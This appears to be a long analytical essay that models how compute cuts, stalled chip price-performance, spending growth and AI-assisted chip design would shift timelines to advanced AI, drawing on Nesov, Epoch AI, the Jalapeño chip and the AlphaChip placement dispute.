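In August the AI Futures Project also started to simulate the training of the leading model explicitly, which makes it possible to study a large, sudden cut in compute. A 2026 estimate using this approach suggests that a company whose research compute was cut to a tenth would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. Research compute here includes experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, all cut by the same proportion.

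Earlier models can't estimate well how much a tenfold cut in computation would slow AI progress, because they multiply all the computation used for training so far by the latest software efficiency. If a forecaster represents the cut by dividing that total by ten, AI instantly becomes much less capable, as if the company had lost its best model, which exaggerates the slowdown. If the forecaster leaves the total alone, progress slows by only about half or less. This understates the slowdown because the model applies each new algorithm to all past training, while a company has to do new training with an algorithm to benefit from it.

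The newer approach treats training as a flow. If T is the training speed in FLOP per year, S the software efficiency and Q the effective compute accumulated so far, then

> dQ/dt = T × S, so the growth rate of Q is T × S/Q

When T falls to a tenth, the growth rate of Q immediately falls to a tenth. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while Q grows slowly.

The long-run slowdown, N, follows from comparing two companies at the same capability Q, one of which has a tenth of the other's compute. The smaller one trains at a tenth of the speed but progresses only N times more slowly, so its software must be 10/N times as efficient. That extra efficiency makes further improvements harder to find. With the same λ and β as before, its software improves more slowly by a factor of 10^λ × (10/N)^β. In the long run Q and S grow at the same rate, so this factor must equal N:

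> N = 10^((λ + β)/(1 + β))

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, N is 6.0. If ideas got harder to find extremely fast, N would approach 10, because better software could never make up for the lost training. If they did not get harder to find at all, N would be 10^0.6, or 4. When compute grows 5.2× a year, the example values imply that algorithms improve 3.4× a year (5.2^0.75), close to the 3.5× that Whitfill and colleagues estimated.

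A forecaster shouldn't apply the sixfold figure directly to a limit on chips, because a chip plateau would remove only future gains, while a government or a war could deprive a company of nine tenths of its existing compute in a day. If price-performance had been growing 49 percent a year and then stopped improving, it would take 5.8 years before a developer had only a tenth of the compute that the old trend would have provided.

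### Two cases for spending

The effect of a plateau in chip price-performance depends on how fast spending grows. Better chips supply only about a quarter of the growth in training compute on a log scale, so if price-performance stopped improving while spending kept growing 3.5× a year, compute would grow 3.5× a year instead of 5.2×.

If spending grew only 1.2× a year, compute would grow 1.79× a year (1.2 × 1.49) without a freeze and 1.2× with one. Growth would then be about three times slower:

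> ln 1.79/ln 1.2 = 3.2

The table gives the number of years it would take for training compute to increase a thousandfold.

| Growth in price-performance | Spending grows 3.5× a year | Spending grows 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5.5 years | 38 years |
| 20% a year | 4.8 years | 19 years |
| 49% a year | 4.2 years | 12 years |
| 100% a year | 3.5 years | 8 years |

Vladimir Nesov's forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the industry will move from the left column towards the right one within a few years. Nesov compared the computers used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the one planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The Abilene system would be about 160 times faster, an increase of 3.55× a year. The cost of such systems was growing 2.35× a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion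 in 2030. Nesov called the 2028 cost borderline plausible, but thought developers could not pay the 2030 cost unless AI had become far more valuable by then.

Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, which Nesov put at 1.4× a year. Training systems would get about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, but another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. The second increase would also bring less benefit, because developers will have used up most of the natural text by the end of this decade.

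One reply to the essay objected that chip production would keep growing and prices would fall. If production grew 1.3× a year and hardware improved 1.2× a year, compute would grow 1.56× a year, and the second factor of 2,000 would take 17 years instead of 22. Nesov answered that lower margins could cut a system's cost by at most about 60 percent, a one-time reduction that would shorten the wait by 2.8 years. If price-performance improves by 49 percent a year, the more recent estimate, the second factor of 2,000 would take 19 years with flat spending and 13 years with spending that grows 1.2× a year.

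Spending has not levelled off yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI also expected its data centres to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. If they reach 12, capacity will have grown 2.5× a year, compared with 3× a year over the previous two years.

The right-hand column can also apply if money is plentiful but chips are scarce, because the chip area available to AI might then grow only 20 to 35 percent a year.

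Algorithmic progress is the largest uncertainty in going from compute to capability. If algorithms keep improving 3.5× a year regardless of compute, a freeze in hardware price-performance would slow AI progress much less. The next table shows how much longer a given improvement in effective compute would take under such a freeze.

| Assumption about algorithms | Spending grows 3.5× a year | Spending grows 1.2× a year |
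|---|---|---|
| They keep improving 3.5× a year | 1.2 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| They slow in proportion to compute | 1.3 times as long | 3.2 times as long |

With fast spending, the choice hardly matters. With slow spending, it decides whether a plateau is a nuisance or a delay of decades.

The top row is probably closer to the truth at first and the bottom row later, because algorithmic progress takes time to respond to slower compute growth. As a rough estimate using the example values of λ and β, if compute growth dropped from 5.2× to 1.2× a year, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in a little over a year and take more than four years to fall to a quarter. Someone replying to Nesov guessed that this rate would take two or three years to halve even if compute and hiring stopped growing, because companies would learn to use what they had more effectively. The same person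 estimated that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. If AI does more of the research, forecasts could stay closer to the top row for longer.

### If chips improve faster

Price-performance could also improve faster than its trend. If it doubled every year, as it roughly did after mid-2024, a thousandfold increase in compute would take 3.5 years instead of 4.2 with fast spending growth, and 8 years instead of 12 with slow spending growth.

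If spending grows slowly, hardware that doubles every year brings the date forward by four years, while a freeze in hardware progress delays it by 26. The difference arises because the waiting time is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so it rises steeply as growth approaches zero. For a forecaster who considers both outcomes equally likely, the average date is therefore later than the trend alone gives, even though the median may not move.

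One-time savings also have a limited effect. The same reply to Nesov suggested that Nvidia's margins could mostly disappear by 2030, making data centres 30 to 60 percent cheaper. A fixed budget would then buy 1.4 to 2.5 times as much computation. That would bring a given milestone forward by 0.6 to 1.6 years if compute grows 1.79× a year, or by about half a year at most if it grows 5.2× a year.

### Which forecasts depend on chips

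Advanced AI that arrives before about 2029 will run on chips that engineers have already designed. Developers will train it mainly on Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, perhaps with the first chips from TSMC's A16 process, in data centres that companies are already building or planning. A failure of stacked transistors or a further delay in the industry's roadmap would come too late to affect it.

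The next table combines the two spending cases to show when physical limits start to matter. In it, training compute grows 5.2× a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. After that, spending grows 1.2× a year and price-performance follows one of four paths. Each row is based on a different assumption about how much training compute advanced AI needs, expressed as a multiple of the amount in use at the end of 2026.

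| Compute needed | Frozen from 2029 | 20% a year | 49% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| 100× | 2036 | 2032 | 2031 | 2030 |
| 1,000× | 2048 | 2038 | 2035 | 2033 |

The dates leave out better algorithms, which would make all of them earlier. They also assume that spending slows abruptly, though it would probably slow over several years, as Lifland's notes assume. But the pattern doesn't depend on these details. The hardware path makes no difference if advanced AI needs only ten times today's compute, but if it needs a thousand times as much, a hardware freeze delays the date by 13 years compared with the present trend.

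The AI Futures Project's current forecasts are near the first row. The group expects AI systems that can do the work of researchers to arrive in 2027. If they do, limits on transistors can affect only what happens afterwards. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave much later medians, 2047 or 2116 depending on how the question defined human-level AI. Chip limits would matter a great deal if AI took that long.

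Forecasts with long timelines have done worse recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the early dates more weight than the 2023 survey did, although 18 months of evidence can't settle what will happen in the 2040s.

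Most individual forecasts cover both periods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, for example, Halstead gave a 60 percent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. Suppose that forecast assumed price-performance would keep growing 49 percent a year, and that price-performance instead grows 20 percent a year from 2029, with spending growing 1.2× a year in both cases. Compute then grows 1.6 times more slowly on a log scale. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, each year of progress expected after the start of 2029 takes 1.6 years. The 60 percent point moves seven months, to August 2030, and the 80 percent point moves about three and a half years, to the middle of 2038.

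With a complete freeze, each year of forecast progress would take 3.2 years, and the 80 percent point would move to 2048. If algorithms kept improving 3.5× a year despite the freeze, it would move only to 2036. A forecaster should therefore apply the delay only to the part of the forecast after about 2029, and work out how much algorithmic progress depends on compute before refining the estimate of minimum transistor size.

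## Allowing for AI that speeds up chip development

If AI can do the work of researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, companies will also use it to develop chips. A forecast that extrapolates the pace of human engineers may then underestimate how fast chips will improve. The size of the error depends on how much of chip development is thinking rather than waiting for factories, and on whether AI needs more computing power to keep improving.

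### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three ways AI could help build better AI. It could improve software, such as training algorithms and data. It could improve chip technology by taking over research that people now do at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Together with robots, it could produce more chips. All three raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable and speeds up the next round of improvements.

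The ceilings in this table are Forethought's, and the delays are rough estimates from recent projects.

| Loop | Delay before an improvement takes effect | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | 3–5 years for a chip, 5–7 for a new process | 2 orders with present technology, about 6 at most without reversible computing |
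| Chip production | 4–5 years for a new factory | About 5 orders on Earth |

The software estimate starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a human brain performs while learning over a lifetime. Forethought expected GPT-6 to need 10²⁹ FLOP of training. If each operation of the trained model were as useful as one in a brain, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person's. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders, because people spend little of their lives studying and brains did not evolve to do research. The total is 9 to 15 orders, with a midpoint of 12. The five-order gap depends heavily on the assumed model. If 10²⁷ FLOP of training were enough to make a model's operations as useful as a brain's, the gap would be three orders.

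The lower figure for chip technology is the 200-fold gain in energy efficiency that silicon chips might still achieve. The higher figure comes from a conversion from Landauer's limit that leaves out most of the switching in a real circuit.

The production estimate multiplies two possible increases. AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity in early 2025, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise 100-fold. It also supposes that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture 3,000-fold. The world now uses about 20 terawatts, so a 3,000-fold increase would bring that to 60,000 terawatts, roughly half the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Capturing all the sun's energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

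The delays matter much more than these ceilings, which no forecast for the 2030s comes near. The supply of lithography machines limits growth in chip production to about 35 percent a year until 2030. Even if that rate continued, production would take 38 years to increase by five orders of magnitude.

### From an idea to an installed chip

A new chip design starts as a description of what the circuits should do. Software turns the description into logic gates. Engineers arrange and wire the gates, check the result, and finally send the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. If the chip uses a new manufacturing process, designers first need the manufacturer's design kit. The manufacturer develops the process by making test wafers, measuring them and changing the recipe. It then has to raise the yield, the share of dies that work, by tracing defects to their causes.

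The times below overlap, and those for test wafers and yield are approximate.

| Step | Typical time | What AI can shorten | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit design | 1.5–3 years | Most of the work | Tests of the first chips |
| Design kit | Ready about 2 years before volume production | Modelling and writing rules | Measurements of real transistors |
| Test wafers | 3–4 months per round | The number of rounds | Each wafer's trip through the factory |
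| Yield learning | 1–2 years | Finding the causes of defects | Making enough wafers to see rare defects |
| Factory construction | 4–5 years, including permits and reaching full output | Planning and paperwork | Building work and delivery of machines |

AI can shorten process development only if it learns more from each wafer. Suppose a process needs 12 consecutive rounds of test wafers, each taking three and a half months. The rounds take 42 months even if the engineers analyse every result instantly. If AI chose the tests well enough to need only six rounds, development would take 21 months. Manufacturers already run many tests in parallel, which limits the time that choosing better tests can save.

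*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same distinction for science in general. It predicts that AI will speed up fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Circuit design is mostly in the first group, since software can estimate a circuit's speed, area and power before anyone builds it, while process development mostly needs such experiments.

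### What AI has contributed to chip design

The best-documented recent case is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) announced that it and Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, partly because OpenAI's models sped up the work. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Both figures are shorter than usual. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives two to three years as the usual time from concept to tape-out, and Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months as the usual design cycle.

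Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* points out that it is unclear how much of the time saved was due to AI. Broadcom has long experience building such chips, and Shan and colleagues also credit OpenAI's spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team.

Cutting design time by a large percentage shortens the whole project by a much smaller one. Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, the first chips arrived about six months later, and OpenAI has scheduled most of the production for the end of 2027. If a conventional project takes 30 months to reach tape-out and another 25 to reach large volumes, cutting the time to tape-out to 16 months shortens that stage by almost half but the whole project by only about a quarter, from 55 months to 41. Even if AI did all the design work in a day, the project would still take more than two years.

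According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI also credits AI assistance with reducing the area of the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits by 10 percent and that of another group of arithmetic circuits by 8 percent. If the entire chip had shrunk by 10 percent, the gain in computation per unit of area would equal about three months of progress in price-performance at the recent rate.

Jalapeño shows how much design can achieve without better transistors, since it uses the same "3 nm" process as Nvidia's Rubin. OpenAI has sent a revised version to the factory that should deliver about 25 percent more performance per watt than the first. Jalapeño's rated 4-bit speed is 13.4 petaFLOP/s at 700 watts, compared with 17.5 at 900 to 1,150 watts for one Rubin die. It is therefore between 2 percent less efficient and 26 percent more efficient than Rubin at peak speed. It did better in text-generation tests,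 but OpenAI supplied those results and the software for both chips was still immature.

In November, OpenAI reported that its models had also improved designs for small general-purpose processors and achieved significant gains on AMD hardware. The three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, all now sell AI agents. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) notes that older tools still check these agents' work. Those tools give AI quick and fairly reliable feedback, which makes circuit design well suited to automation. Training data is harder to get because, as Huxiu explains, most real designs stay inside the companies that made them.

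There is much less evidence that AI speeds up lithography or the search for new transistor materials than there is for chip design. AI can help calculate mask patterns or suggest a better contact metal, but someone still has to print the pattern or build the transistor. The gains so far support a modest increase in the expected rate of chip design, but little change yet in the expected rate of progress in manufacturing processes.

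### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Google made one of the earliest claims that AI could outperform chip engineers. Its system, now called AlphaChip, arranges macros, the large blocks of a chip such as memory arrays. It places them one at a time and receives a score based on estimated wire length, block density and wiring congestion. Reinforcement learning trains it to choose placements that score well. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google's researchers said that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts.

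Other researchers could not reproduce the result, partly because Google had not released all the data and code. Markov's *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* argued that the *Nature* paper had left out critical steps of the method. The publisher of Markov's article has since attached a notice that it is investigating the article's content and disclosures. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that critics had not run the method as the *Nature* paper described, in particular by skipping the initial training on other chips and using too little computing power.

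Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) addressed these objections in later tests, reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They started from the trained model Google had released, doubled the suggested number of training rounds, and added designs for a "7 nm" process. They compared AlphaChip with human experts, a commercial tool from Cadence, and simulated annealing, an old method that tries random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Annealing and the human experts generally did better than AlphaChip with far less computation. Once fully wired, AlphaChip's layouts for three designs needed 9 to 44 percent more wire than Cadence's.

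Google has not withdrawn its claims. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that the system laid out parts of three generations of the company's TPU chips. Baxtel's *Google DeepMind refutes criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* reports that Google also said an investigation by *Nature* had found in its favour, and that the chip company MediaTek planned to use the system. Use in real products shows that AlphaChip's layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than the layouts other tools would have produced, and the public tests suggest that they are not.

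Whether AlphaChip's reported gains hold up hardly affects a forecast, because even in the *Nature* paper's own results, its layouts used on average only 3 percent less power than human ones across five blocks. The more useful lesson is that AI should be compared with the best existing software. Engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so a comparison with unaided people would exaggerate the gain.

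### The research needed to keep Moore's law going

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed roughly constant. The economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers:

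> research productivity = growth rate of transistor count ÷ effective number of researchers

Productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year, halving about every ten years. The fall across the industry was between 8- and 26-fold, depending on which companies' spending the team counted. The calculation assumes that Moore's law did not slow down, and any slowdown would make the fall larger.

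Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder", arguing that there is no reason to expect each doubling to take the same effort as the one before when it adds far more transistors. This is a fair point about what counts as an idea, but it does not affect a forecast of training compute, which depends on percentage growth.

At this rate, research effort has to double every ten years to keep Moore's law at its old pace. If the number of human researchers stayed constant, then after ten years AI would have to do as much research as all of them, and after twenty years about three times as much. That requirement is modest, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's.

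But Moore's law has already slowed. In the middle case for the industry's roadmap, density grows only 5 to 10 percent a year, compared with 41 percent when it doubled every two years. If progress were proportional to research effort, returning to the old pace would take about four to seven times the present effort, and effort would then have to keep doubling every ten years. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, because researchers duplicated one another's work, returning to the old pace would take 13 to 50 times the present effort.

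AI might supply that much thinking quickly. If it now did 1 percent as much chip research as people do and its output grew tenfold a year, total effort would double in two years and reach 11 times its present level in three. But this calculation assumes that AI's work can fully replace research spending, and the spending Bloom and colleagues counted also paid for wafers, machines and laboratories, which AI doesn't multiply.

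Suppose that half the time needed for each advance is thinking and half is physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

> 1 ÷ (0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1.8

Density would then grow 9 to 19 percent a year, well short of Moore's law. Unlimited thinking would raise the factor only to 2. To get further, AI would have to reduce the number of experiments or find a design that avoids the physical obstacle.

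### Can software improve on fixed hardware?

Chip limits would matter much less if AI could reach very high ability through software alone. The main argument against that possibility is that AI research also needs experiments. Researchers must train models to learn whether a new algorithm works, and some improvements appear only in large models. Without more chips, extra AI researchers would mostly wait to run experiments, and in Whitfill and colleagues' model they would add nothing.

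One reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can find mistakes before a run starts, learn more from small models and choose more promising ideas. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. This effect is weaker if researchers have to test their ideas on the largest models, since companies tend to use efficiency gains to make those models more capable rather than to reduce the compute they use.

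A small change to the earlier model of algorithmic progress shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, and the amount of research it can do rises in proportion to software efficiency, A. With λ for how much extra research helps and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find,

> growth rate of A ∝ A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. The table starts from the past rate of 3.5× a year and shows how long software would take to become a thousand or a million times as efficient.

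| Assumption | λ − β | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software adds researchers but no experiments | −0.5 | 49 years | 1,600 years |
| It adds both, but ideas get harder to find faster | −0.2 | 12 years | 59 years |
| The two effects balance | 0 | 5.5 years | 11 years |
| Extra research outweighs the difficulty | +0.2 | 3.0 years | 3.7 years |

The second row uses the earlier example values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8. The first row assumes that half of λ comes from researchers and half from experiments. If AI doubled the starting rate, every time in the table would halve. Nobody knows λ and β accurately enough to choose between the rows, and changing the difference by only 0.4 cuts the time from 59 years to less than four. The model also leaves out Forethought's ceiling and the months a company needs to train each new AI model.

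AI already speeds up research at leading companies. METR's estimate for Anthropic implies that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. At OpenAI, a team working with an AI agent that wrote much of the Jalapeño chip's software more than doubled the chip's text output in some settings in less than two weeks, without changing the hardware. Such gains end when a program reaches the chip's rated speed, but better learning algorithms are not close to any comparable limit.

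Neither case settles the dispute, because both companies were also getting more chips. A more informative test would be a company whose computing power stayed flat for a year while AI did most of its research. If its algorithms kept improving at the old rate or faster, λ would probably be at least as large as β. According to the 2026 estimate, a tenfold cut in compute would slow a company about sixfold. This suggests chips still matter a great deal, but the estimate rests on similar assumptions about λ and β.

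### Adjusting the forecast

If software progress can accelerate without more hardware, chip limits matter only until AI can take over the research. If transistors stopped improving after that, it would affect how many copies of the AI could run, but it would not prevent rapid progress.

If the need for experiments limits software progress, AI progress will still depend on the growth of computing power, so AI's effect on chips will matter. Most of the benefit would come in the 2030s, because chips take years to develop and produce. If AI can do nearly all chip design from the end of 2027, and a design takes six months followed by Jalapeño's 25 months from tape-out to large volumes, the first such chips would arrive in quantity in the middle of 2030. If AI also cut TSMC's five to seven years for a new process by a third, a process started at the end of 2027 would reach large volumes in 2031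 or 2032.

A forecaster can allow for faster design by shortening the time between chip generations. If price-performance would otherwise grow 20 percent a year, and AI reduced the interval from 24 to 18 months with the same gain per generation, growth would rise to

> 1.20^(24/18) = 1.275, or about 27 percent a year

In the earlier scenario where spending grows only 1.2× a year from 2029, faster chip development would move the arrival of a model that needs a thousand times today's training compute from late 2038 to mid-2037. The date would move less if faster design used up the remaining improvements sooner, so that each chip generation improved less on the last.

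Since the software dispute is unresolved, most forecasters will give some weight to both sides. They should forecast the two cases separately and combine the probabilities for each year. Someone who gives software-only acceleration a 40 percent chance would apply the hardware delay in the other 60 percent of scenarios. Shortening every delay by 40 percent instead would hide the long delays that remain possible if AI research needs more chips.
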